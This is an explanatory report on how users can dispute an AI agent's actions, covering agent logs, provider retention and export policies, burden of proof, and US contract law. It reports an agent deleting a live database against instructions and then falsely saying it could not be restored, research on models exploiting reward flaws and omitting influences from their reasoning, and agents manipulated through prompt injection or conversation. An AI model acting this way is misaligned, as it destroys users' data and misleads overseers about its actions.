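# Disputing what an AI agent did: evidence, access to records and the burden of proof between users and providers

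## What has to be proved when a user disputes an agent's action?

An AI agent carries out tasks for a user by acting in other systems, such as by buying goods, sending messages or deleting files. When a user objects to an action, somebody has to work out what happened, and most of the records that would help belong to the company that runs the agent. Courts have long had rules for disputes in which one side holds the evidence. Those rules determine who must bring proof and who loses when there is not enough of it.

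Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway, and the user disputes the charge. The provider (the company that offers the agent) has a record of the instruction not to buy. The shop has an order that came through the user's account, and the payment service has a charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task the user set.

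Part of the reason is technical. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets a user permit one application to act inside another service. OAuth generates an access token, data that the application presents to get in. The user may have approved that access weeks earlier, for shopping in general. At checkout the shop sees a valid token and fills the order, but it doesn't see the instruction "do not buy", which stays in the provider's systems. The shop may also recognise the provider without knowing which agent it dealt with, and the payment service may list the same customer under a different identifier. A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require real-time records of what such agents do, but Luitel notes that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence from one company to the next.

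Besides the user and the provider, a dispute can involve the model developer (which trained the underlying model and may be the same company as the provider), the counterparty (here the shop), and the bank or card network that moved the money. Because these companies divide the work, each knows only part of what happened. Under a payments partnership announced in June, OpenAI's agents were to browse and buy while Visa authorised payments and watched for fraud, Quartz (2026) reported. A bank in that position may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, a problem raised at a banking conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The shop may know even less, since an organisation that accepts an unregistered agent does not know who the customer is or whether the customer authorised the agent at all, according to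 *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

The single complaint "It bought a shirt I told it not to buy" raises four separate questions, and evidence that answers one of them may be useless for another.

### Did the agent do it?

Agents typically work inside the user's own account; *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls them "account-level proxies". To the shop, an agent's order can look just like one placed by the user, a teenager who knows the password, or a thief. Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that once a customer has set up a login, nobody checks their identity again, and the retailer can only assume that the customer is the one buying. Nametag sells identity checks, but Painter's description of how shop accounts work is fair.

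To establish whether an agent placed a disputed order, someone needs a record that links the order to that agent at that time. The best evidence would be an entry in the agent's action log (the time-ordered record of its instructions, tool calls and results) that matches an order number in the shop's system.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log did not cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao calls the fourth email "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. If the provider's log contained no checkout for the shirt, the user and the provider would be in the same position, each suspecting the other on the same evidence.

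### Was the action within the user's authority?

Authority means what the user has permitted the agent to do on their behalf. Proving it requires evidence of what the permission covered, when the user gave it, and whether they had withdrawn it. In the shirt case, the access token and the instruction support opposite conclusions about authority. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis appears in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), expect courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorised what it did. The answer is open to dispute when the permission is broad and the task is narrow.

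*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay that, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao interprets Heyneman's request as authorising the agent to seek access to Davos, but not to make a five-figure commitment. Yao concedes, however, that when a user authorises broad outreach, the ordinary language of authority can support either conclusion.

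One remedy is to make the user approve each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires a security check every time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) says the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. If the shirt had been bought through such a system, there should be an approval on file, and the lack of one would help the user a good deal.

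A record of the user's approval would prove less than it seems to. According to Zhao, a confirmation logged by the agent's own interface shows only an interface event attributed to an account. Even a properly recorded grant of permission does not show what the person understood. Approval for every purchase is also unlikely to last, since OpenAI says it aims for users to delegate more over time.

### Did the action depart from the instruction?

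An agent can stay within its authority and still get the job wrong. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to book a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

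Card dispute rules don't easily cover an agent that buys the wrong thing. According to Global News, Visa said in June 2026 that it would apply the same basic rules to agent transactions as to any other, starting with whether the consumer really intended the transaction. That test suits a stolen card. It is harder to apply to the holidaymaker, who intended to buy flights but not the ones the agent bought.

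The first evidence needed here is a complete record of the user's exact words. "Do not buy it" is a clear instruction, but a later "fine, go ahead" would override it, so a screenshot of the first message alone proves little. A mandate, which is a record of what the user authorised and within what limits, can help. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, uses digitally signed mandates. Wagman notes that a signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly. In the holiday example, someone would still have to decide how far from the beach is too far.

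Yao would have courts examine the step that caused the harm. They would check the log for a goal set by a human and a chain of subgoals or tool calls leading from it to that step. They would then ask whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk action, such as an irreversible or legally consequential one, without confirmation. The method is sensible, but it assumes that the court has the log.

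### What caused the departure?

Even if everyone accepts that the agent bought the shirt against instructions, the reason matters because it affects who should pay. The user may have written something ambiguous earlier in the conversation. The model may have made an error. A malicious web page may have carried hidden text that the agent treated as a command, a trick known as prompt injection. Or the shop may have been at fault, for example if its "save for later" button placed an order.

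Outsiders can sometimes manipulate an agent without hidden text, just by talking to it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded an agent running a shop to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Wagman names two more parties that might be responsible for a disputed action, the merchant's own agent and the platform that ranked the options, and argues that no current rule determines which party is responsible.

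This question requires the most evidence: what the agent read and produced at each step, which version of the model was running, and what the shop's page looked like at that moment. Even all of this may not be enough. An agent's log can run to hundreds of steps, with a single early step causing the failure, and finding that step by hand is expensive and gives inconsistent results, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

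Automated tracing is not yet dependable either. *ReCast* (2026) had three AI models read the logs of 1,496 failed runs and each name the step where the run first went wrong. Their usable answers were unanimous in 766 cases, about half. Two of the three agreed in another 346, and the remaining 384 went to manual review. Even when the models agree, they can be wrong, since they may all miss the same things.

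*FALAT* (2026) tested a tracing method on logs where the decisive step was already known. The method found that step 46.0% of the time in one set of logs and 29.1% in a harder set. Those runs used MiniMax 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and the stronger models now available would probably do better. *SIRCA* (2026) starts from a user's negative feedback, which is closer to a consumer dispute, and describes tracing a complaint to its root cause as still challenging. All of this is debugging research by people who already had the logs, which the shirt buyer does not have at the start of a dispute.

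### Who has to prove it?

Economists call this imbalance information asymmetry, when one side of a dealing knows, or can find out, things that the other cannot. The shirt buyer has a chat window, a card statement and a parcel, while the provider can look up what its agent did. *Right to History* (2026) separates three things that people need after handing work to an agent: to know what happened, to prove it to others, and to check that the agent stayed within its limits. The buyer may know what happened but be unable to prove it. The provider also lacks some information, because it cannot know whether someone else in the house placed the order.

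The burden of proof determines how a court treats such gaps, and it has two parts. The first is the duty to produce enough evidence for the court to take the point seriously, which the buyer might meet with the card statement and a copy of the instruction. The second is the duty to persuade the court, once all the evidence is in, that the claim is true. Both usually fall on whoever brings the claim, so it matters which side is left without the money. If the charge stands and the buyer sues for a refund, the buyer must prove the case, but if the buyer never paid and the shop sues for the price, the shop must prove that there was a sale and that it bound the buyer.

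The standard of proof is how persuasive the evidence must be. In civil cases, English courts apply the "balance of probabilities" and American courts usually apply a "preponderance of the evidence". Both mean more likely than not, which is far less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. Some EU countries, including Germany, in principle require more in civil cases, where the judge must be convinced.

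Even under the lower standard, a user with a good case can lose, depending on what exactly they have to prove. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that the model erred, a 35% chance that a malicious page misled it, and a 25% chance that the shop's site was faulty. Model error is the most likely explanation, but a user who has to prove it loses because 40% is less than half. If the law also made the provider liable for agents that malicious pages can fool, the first two probabilities would add up to 75% and the user would win.

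One way to ease the task is a rebuttable presumption, which is a fact the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. For instance, a legislature could require courts to presume that the agent malfunctioned once a buyer shows an instruction not to buy and a purchase made through the agent. The provider would then have to show some other cause. In US federal civil cases, a presumption by default shifts only the duty to produce evidence, not the duty to persuade. Other rules shift both. A presumption can also work against the user. If a court presumed that whoever is logged in is the account holder, the buyer would have to prove otherwise.

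The burden of proof matters most when records are missing. When records are complete, the evidence usually favors one side, so the burden seldom decides the dispute. Zhao proves that if two different histories would leave identical records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, then no reliable rule that uses only those records can decide whether the claim is true. An auditor can then report that the claim is undecidable. A court may go further and weigh which history is more likely, but it must still rule if the two seem equally likely, and in that case the party with the burden of proof loses.

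In the shirt case that would usually be the buyer, who never controlled the log and could not have preserved it. Yao argues that missing or self-serving logs can justify shifting the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. They can also justify an adverse inference, which is a conclusion drawn against a party because it lost, destroyed or withheld evidence. One objection is that logs sometimes fail without any wrongdoing, and the buyer may in fact have ordered the shirt.

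## What records does an agent leave, and who holds them?

Suppose the shirt buyer's agent works in a cloud browser, a web browser running on the provider's computers. The buyer types the instruction, closes the laptop, and gets a parcel three days later. By then the task has left about a dozen records with several companies. The table lists the main ones and how long companies typically keep them.

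| Record | Who holds it | What the user usually sees | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages and agent's replies | Provider | All of them | Until the user deletes the chat or a set period ends |
| Hidden system instructions | Provider | Little or nothing | Rarely stated |
| Memory from earlier chats | Provider | The current version | Until someone changes or deletes it |
| Reasoning trace | Provider or model developer | A summary, or nothing | Rarely stated |
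| Tool calls and their results | Provider | Progress messages, sometimes the details | Often as long as the chat |
| Screenshots | Provider | Some of them | Often as long as the chat |
| Approvals and permission settings | Provider | The question and answer in the chat, and the current settings | Often as long as the chat; settings until changed |
| Model version | Provider | A model name at most | Rarely stated |
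| Access token or signed-in session | Provider and shop | Whether the account is connected | Until it expires or the user clears it |
| Order and web server logs | Shop | The order confirmation | Orders for years, server logs often far less |
| Payment entry | Bank or card network | A line on the statement | Usually years |

### From the instruction to the charge

The user's instruction is the easiest record to find because it is in the chat. But the model also reads system instructions, also called a system prompt, which the provider puts ahead of the user's message and most users never see. The provider might use them to tell the agent to ask before paying, or to finish tasks without asking too many questions. A user who hasn't seen them can't tell whether the agent also disobeyed the provider.

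Many agents also carry notes from one conversation to the next. Anthropic keeps Claude's notes as a list of short files that the user can read, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude adds to them during a chat. If an old note that the buyer liked quick reorders had influenced the purchase, the file might have changed by the time the buyer checked it.

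The agent then works in rounds. The model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, for example to open a page or click a button, then reads the result and decides what to do next. Each round should leave an entry in the action log, but engineers decide what an entry contains long before any dispute. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a tutorial for lawyers and records managers, lists some of the choices. A system may log a tool call with or without its details, keep entries for 30 days or 400, record every request or one in 100, and leave out which version of the model answered. The essay calls such a log the first draft of the operator's defence. The tutorial's fictional tutor fairly rejects the implied motive, since engineers mostly make these choices to save money and fix bugs. Whatever the reason, a buyer can't use the log to show what the agent ordered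 if it records a checkout but not what was in the basket. Zhao finds this gap in a draft internet standard for agents, whose minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient.

Screenshots may be the best evidence of what a shop's page looked like. Anthropic says its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and that these become part of the conversation. Google lists screenshots, page content and sign-in cookies among the data it collects from the remote browser that Gemini uses.

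Screenshots can be missing for the actions in dispute. OpenAI's earlier product, ChatGPT agent, let users take control of its browser to type a password and captured no screenshots while they did so, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. This protected the password, but if the provider claimed that the user had clicked "buy" during that time, no screenshot could disprove it.

Signing in leaves another record. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that in the current cloud browser, the user types a password into a secure form that the model cannot see, and ChatGPT doesn't store the password. The signed-in session persists for later tasks until it expires, so the sign-in, like an access token, may be much older than the disputed order.

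The same browser has more than one kind of approval. Users can have ChatGPT ask before it visits any new site, let it approve sites that seem safe, or allow every site. ChatGPT is also designed to ask separately, in the chat, for confirmation of a payment. A provider that produces a record of "approval" therefore needs to say which kind it is.

The buyer may not know which model placed the order. In ChatGPT Work, which includes the cloud browser, users can choose a specific model or leave the setting on "Default", which combines several models and levels of reasoning on one slider, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. The provider may also rent its model from another company, which then temporarily holds a copy of the exchange. By default, Anthropic deletes such business customers' inputs and Claude's outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and misuse. If a shopping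 service that ran on Claude lost its own log, Anthropic's copy could be deleted before the buyer had read the card statement.

The shop has the order number, the item, the account and the time. Its server may also have logged the visitor's network address and the name the browser gave, but these often don't identify an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents. Only seven had stable, published browser names and network addresses that a website could check, and six explicitly imitated ordinary Chrome traffic. ChatGPT agent was the only one that digitally signed every request, so that a shop could verify where it came from. OpenAI has since retired that product.

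The bank's entry usually has only an amount, a merchant and a time. Matching it to the shop's and the provider's entries is far easier if all three share an identifier. Zhao illustrates this with an invented case about emails. For one email, a server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment. For another, the agent's log lacked the identifier and the server had lost that hour's entries when its operator moved storage, so nobody could tell whether a person had approved the email.

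### What three providers keep and hand over

OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. It then schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it needs to keep them longer for security or legal reasons or has already unlinked them from the user's account. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat. A buyer who deletes the conversation may therefore destroy the best evidence that they told the agent not to buy.

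It is less clear how long OpenAI keeps screenshots. It kept those from the retired ChatGPT agent until the user deleted the chat, then erased them within 90 days. The help page for the new cloud browser gives no retention period for screenshots and says only that ChatGPT handles information from websites according to the user's data settings.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company also keeps consumer chats until the user deletes them, then erases them within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years. It may also keep chats longer "to resolve disputes", which could help a buyer who complains promptly, though the wording leaves the choice to Anthropic.

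Some of an agent's work disappears even if the user deletes nothing. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. When it runs in the cloud, it saves the files it delivers to the user but not its working files, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. If Cowork had put its shortlist of shirts only in a working file, the list would be gone when the session ended.

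Google says it deletes activity in Gemini, its assistant, after 18 months by default. Users can shorten or lengthen that period, review or delete their prompts, or turn off the setting that keeps activity. Google's consumer agent, Gemini Spark, may draw on connected apps, earlier chats, location and websites where the user is signed in, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. A list of the user's prompts would record little of a task with so many inputs. Google may hold much more. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reported that a revised privacy notice in May 2026 made clear that Google collects information about the AI's reasoning steps during tasks.

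Users can request an export of their records. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the export can take up to seven days to arrive and contains chat history and "other relevant account data". If users request it from ChatGPT's settings, the download link lasts 24 hours. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* describes a file with conversations, account data and voice recordings, but not the original files users uploaded. Its link also lasts 24 hours and may work only once. Neither page mentions tool calls or screenshots, so users have to open the file to find out whether it includes them.

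Some large organisations get more. Companies use Anthropic's Compliance API to collect records of their staff's use. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says Enterprise customers can now retrieve a single transcript of each Cowork session, including prompts, responses, the content of tool calls, identifiers and timestamps. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company stores these transcripts for six years by default when sessions run on employees' own machines. Anthropic can evidently produce a readable record of what its agent did, and it built the product for compliance departments. The compliance logs OpenAI gave business customers for the old ChatGPT agent included the conversations but not the agent's individual actions or reasoning.

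Employees may have less access than consumers. OpenAI's Business and Enterprise users cannot export their own data and have to ask whoever runs the workspace. Anthropic's Team and Enterprise users can export theirs only if an owner turns the option on. Users may have a legal right to more data than any of these tools provide.

### How much do providers disclose?

The three companies above publish more than most. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions with visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no way to monitor usage, or only notified users when they reached a limit.

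Public information about safety was also incomplete. The researchers looked for eight kinds of it for each agent, such as test results and protections against misuse, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing most often for business agents (66% of entries) and browser agents (60%), and less often for chat assistants (44%). The companies had four weeks to correct the findings, but fewer than a quarter responded, and only four made substantive comments.

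The Index describes the market at the end of 2025, and some of the products have since changed or been discontinued. Its researchers relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents. A blank entry therefore means that they found no information, and the provider may still keep excellent logs.

Documents about agents also cover monitoring in more detail than what happens after a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public sources, mostly research papers. They found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37 sources, of ways to recover from an error in two, and of a way for people to challenge an action in one. They chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so the sample doesn't represent the whole industry. If anything, that choice should have made such descriptions easier to find.

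### Why can't the provider just run the task again?

If the log lacks detail, giving the agent the same instruction again to see whether it buys the shirt rarely settles the dispute. One reason is that language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. An agent makes many such choices in a row, and if it opens a different shop at step three, the rest of the run may have nothing in common with the original.

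Even with the randomness turned off, a model can give different answers to the same question. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to an open model 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". They differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. When the researchers rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 responses matched. Exact repetition is therefore possible in principle, but only if the provider ran the original task on such software and kept every input.

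The model may also have changed since the agent acted. Providers update models and the software around them, often without the user noticing. They also withdraw whole products. OpenAI retired its Atlas browser in August 2026 and warned users that their browsing history would not transfer automatically, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work*. A provider could keep old versions for investigations, at some cost.

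The shop's prices also change, its items sell out, and it may redesign a confusing button after the first few complaints. Someone who hid malicious text in a page can remove it the same afternoon. ComplexDiscovery offers for debate the proposition that the material a system retrieves is the first part of the record to disappear. The provider would also have to stop the test from ordering a second shirt, which means using a copy of the shop that may not behave like the original.

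Reruns still have some value. If the provider kept the page content and tool results, it could feed them back to the same model 100 times and record the next step each time. If the model pressed "buy" in 60 of those runs, model error would look likely. If it never did, the buyer's case would be weaker, though an event that happens once in 1,000 runs would probably not appear in 100. Either result would be evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but the court needs the original records to establish what it did on the day in dispute.

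### Does the agent's reasoning show why it acted?

The reasoning trace can help show why the agent bought the shirt, since the model produced it just before acting, but even the full trace can leave out what mattered to the decision. Users often get only a summary, which a second model may have written. Providers have reasons to hide the full text, such as making their models harder to copy.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models disclose in their reasoning what influenced their answers. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In one version, the user mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and in another, the answer was hidden in the question's formatting or data. When a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably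 because of the hint, the researchers checked whether it acknowledged using the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The traces that didn't mention the hint were, on average, longer than those that did.

The researchers also trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw that let them earn a high score for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks, they mentioned the flaw in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

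A planted hint is similar to text on a shop's page that steers an agent towards a purchase. The agent might write in its trace that the shirt was a good match at a good price and never mention the text, so a court reading the trace would find a sensible explanation for the purchase but not its cause.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, tested models without planted hints. The researchers asked pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for cases in which a model gave the same answer to both and made up reasons for each. They found this pattern in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not disclose most of the hints in Anthropic's test, however, so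 a low rate on one kind of question is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

Whether a trace reveals that a model used a hint seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, the trace nearly always showed that it had used the hint. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), automated monitors given the reasoning caught much more misbehaviour than monitors given only actions and final answers.

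These results suggest that if an agent worked out an elaborate plan to get around a spending limit, the plan would probably be in the trace. Clicking the wrong button or following a nudge from a web page takes hardly any reasoning, so the trace could easily contain no sign of it. The experiments used models from 2025, and the percentages may differ for current ones. An investigator can use a trace to find leads, then check them against the tool calls and screenshots.

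Explanations the agent gives afterwards deserve less trust. When the buyer asks "Why did you order it?", the model reads the conversation so far and writes a plausible answer, generally without any record of the computation that led to the order. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a small example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model estimated the rough total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

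Models may have some ability to report on their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. This is a remarkable scientific result, but the rate is too low to make a model's account of its own workings reliable evidence in a dispute.

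An incident in July 2025 shows the risk of relying on an agent's account of its own actions. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty results. It also told him that the data could not be restored because it had destroyed every earlier version.

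The second claim was false. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function, and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating its agent's development databases from live ones. A user who believed the claim might have given up on the data, or sought compensation for a loss that the rollback could have reversed. Lemkin could check the claim by trying the rollback, but he had no similar way to check whether the agent had "panicked".

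## Who is bound by the agent's action when nothing more can be proved?

The shirt buyer may ask the shop to cancel the sale or, if the sale stands, ask the provider to cover the cost. In either dispute, whoever makes a claim must prove it. But the law usually treats an agent's act as the act of the person who used it, so the shop has little to prove. Separate rules govern what the buyer can recover from a bank or card company.

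Suppose no more evidence will turn up than the instruction in the chat and the shop's record of the order.

### How American law attributes an agent's purchase

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It covers "electronic agents", programs that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* both suggest that AI shopping agents could fit this definition. In New York, a court might apply the federal E-SIGN Act, which upholds contracts made by electronic agents as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind.

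Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic order is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and the shop may prove this with any kind of evidence, including a password or other security check. The drafters' official comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own, such as an order placed by a computer that its owner has programmed to order goods when stock runs low.

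If the shop sues for the price, it has to prove that the order is attributable to the buyer. UETA doesn't presume that whoever logged in was the account holder, so the login is only one piece of evidence. A buyer who suspects a thief can contest attribution, but truthfully saying "my agent did it" more or less concedes it.

Section 9 also makes the effect of an order depend on its context, including any agreement between the parties. The buyer could argue that an order placed against instructions should have no effect, but the shop never saw the instructions, and courts generally judge a contract by what each side's conduct would convey to a reasonable person on the other side.

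Section 14 of UETA removes the defence that nobody meant to buy. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing, and an electronic agent can also form one with a human. Lewis Silkin's *The rise of AI agents* (2025) describes how one agent ordered a $50 pizza through another after a user wrote a short post that did not specify the type of pizza, vendor, quantity or price. Lewis Silkin considers the position in English law open to question, but in a state that has adopted UETA, the lack of human review would not by itself undo the sale.

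According to the official comment, the intention needed for a contract comes from the "programming and use" of the machine. Proskauer points out that the developer programs an AI tool while the consumer uses it, and the two may want different things. For instance, a developer might steer purchases towards a preferred shop. In 1999 the drafters foresaw agents that could learn and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts room to interpret the definition to fit such agents. But they also described an electronic agent as a tool, so a court that follows them will probably hold the buyer to the shirt order.

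### Why the right to undo an error rarely helps

Section 10 of UETA looks more promising because it lets an individual undo an electronic order that resulted from their own error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. A typical case is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation page. The individual must promptly notify the other side, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. States have enacted this wording closely, as in the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*.

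This right doesn't cover the shirt order, because the buyer's own agent made the error and the buyer never dealt with the shop's system. The official comment excludes errors made by an electronic agent.

Some lawyers read the section more generously. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, take it to mean that users can reverse a purchase if their own agent gave them no means to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it similarly. This rule would be sensible because the provider designs the agent and could add a confirmation step, but it is hard to find in the text.

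A court could get closer to it by treating the agent as the provider's electronic agent, and the buyer's typed instructions as dealings with that agent. A buyer who typed "buy it" by mistake would then have made an error in dealing with someone else's agent. But the "other person" whom the buyer must notify would seem to be the provider, and the section gives no reason why the shop should then lose its sale. In any case, the shirt buyer typed the instruction correctly.

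Even if a court treated the agent's error as the buyer's, it might rule for the shop. Many online shops show a final page with the items and the total before they accept an order, and the agent could have stopped there. The official comment gives such a page as an example of an opportunity to correct an error. Stern and Greenwood also see a problem for shops in their own reading, which could mean that no purchase by an agent is final until the user has had a chance to review it.

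Another part of section 10 applies only when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to catch changes and errors. If one side follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the side that followed it can undo an order if the procedure would have caught the change or error. One example in the comment is a buyer's own computer system turning an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000, so an AI agent's alteration might qualify. If the shop had agreed to text the buyer a code before every order and then skipped the text, the buyer would have a good argument for undoing the order.

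The remaining cases fall under other law, including the general law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood describe the test from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially harm the person who made the mistake, and that person must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable (grossly unfair).

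In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who needs to be in Paris, Texas. If the agent left the French hotel a note about a conference in Texas, the hotel arguably had reason to know of the mistake. A shop would have no such reason if it received an order for one shirt at the normal price, but it might if the order were for 100 self-heating mugs, another of their examples. An absurd error can therefore be easier to undo than a modest one, and the evidence for it is often in the order itself, which the buyer can get without the provider's log.

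It is also unclear whose knowledge counts when software runs both sides of a deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and held that the exchange had been wrong to cancel the trades. Under that approach, a shirt buyer would have to show that the people who built the shop's checkout knew about mistaken orders from agents.

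Buyers in the EU and the UK have a much simpler remedy. They can normally cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so nobody has to prove what the agent did. They may have to pay the return postage. This right does not cover flights or hotel rooms for specific dates, so it would not help a family whose agent booked the wrong weekend.

### Can software be an agent in law?

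Agency law governs people who act for someone else, called the principal. A sales representative is one example. Such an agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told them they may do. The instruction "Do not buy it" would rule out actual authority to buy the shirt.

The principal may still have to honour the deal because of apparent authority. This arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. A private instruction that the outsider never saw makes no difference. If the buyer once connected the AI agent to an account at the shop and allowed it to place orders, the shop could say it relied on that permission.

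The shop would have to prove apparent authority, which could be difficult if the agent browsed like an ordinary customer. If the shop thought it was dealing with the buyer in person, it would not have believed that anyone was acting on the buyer's behalf. The shop would do better to rely on section 9 of UETA, or to argue that people who let software use their accounts should bear the risk.

Lawyers disagree about whether agency law should apply to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) says a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is a tool of whoever uses it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* presents agency law as one possible framework, but notes that it assumes human agents capable of intent and judgement. There is still a case for borrowing agency law's rules by analogy, because they take account of what the user allowed and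 what the shop could see, whereas treating software as a mere tool makes the user's instruction almost irrelevant.

The analogy with human agents fails when an AI agent exceeds its authority. A human agent in that position may have to compensate the people harmed, but Proskauer points out that an AI tool is not a legal person and cannot be liable. The provider is the obvious substitute if the law treats it as the user's agent and the software as the provider's tool.

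Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* outlines three versions of the relationship between user and provider, based on Diana Stern's work. The provider could be a fiduciary, which owes the user loyalty, a technology supplier, which leaves all the risk with the user, or a contractor, whose duties the contract defines. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* argues for making both developers and deployers fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high. Forkast reports that a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026, would impose duties of this kind that users could not sign away.

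Whether the provider is treated as the user's legal agent or as a software supplier would affect the evidence as well as the outcome, because a legal agent, unlike a company that merely supplies software, generally has to keep accounts of money spent for the principal. According to *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), providers currently do not generally accept a fiduciary role in their consumer terms.

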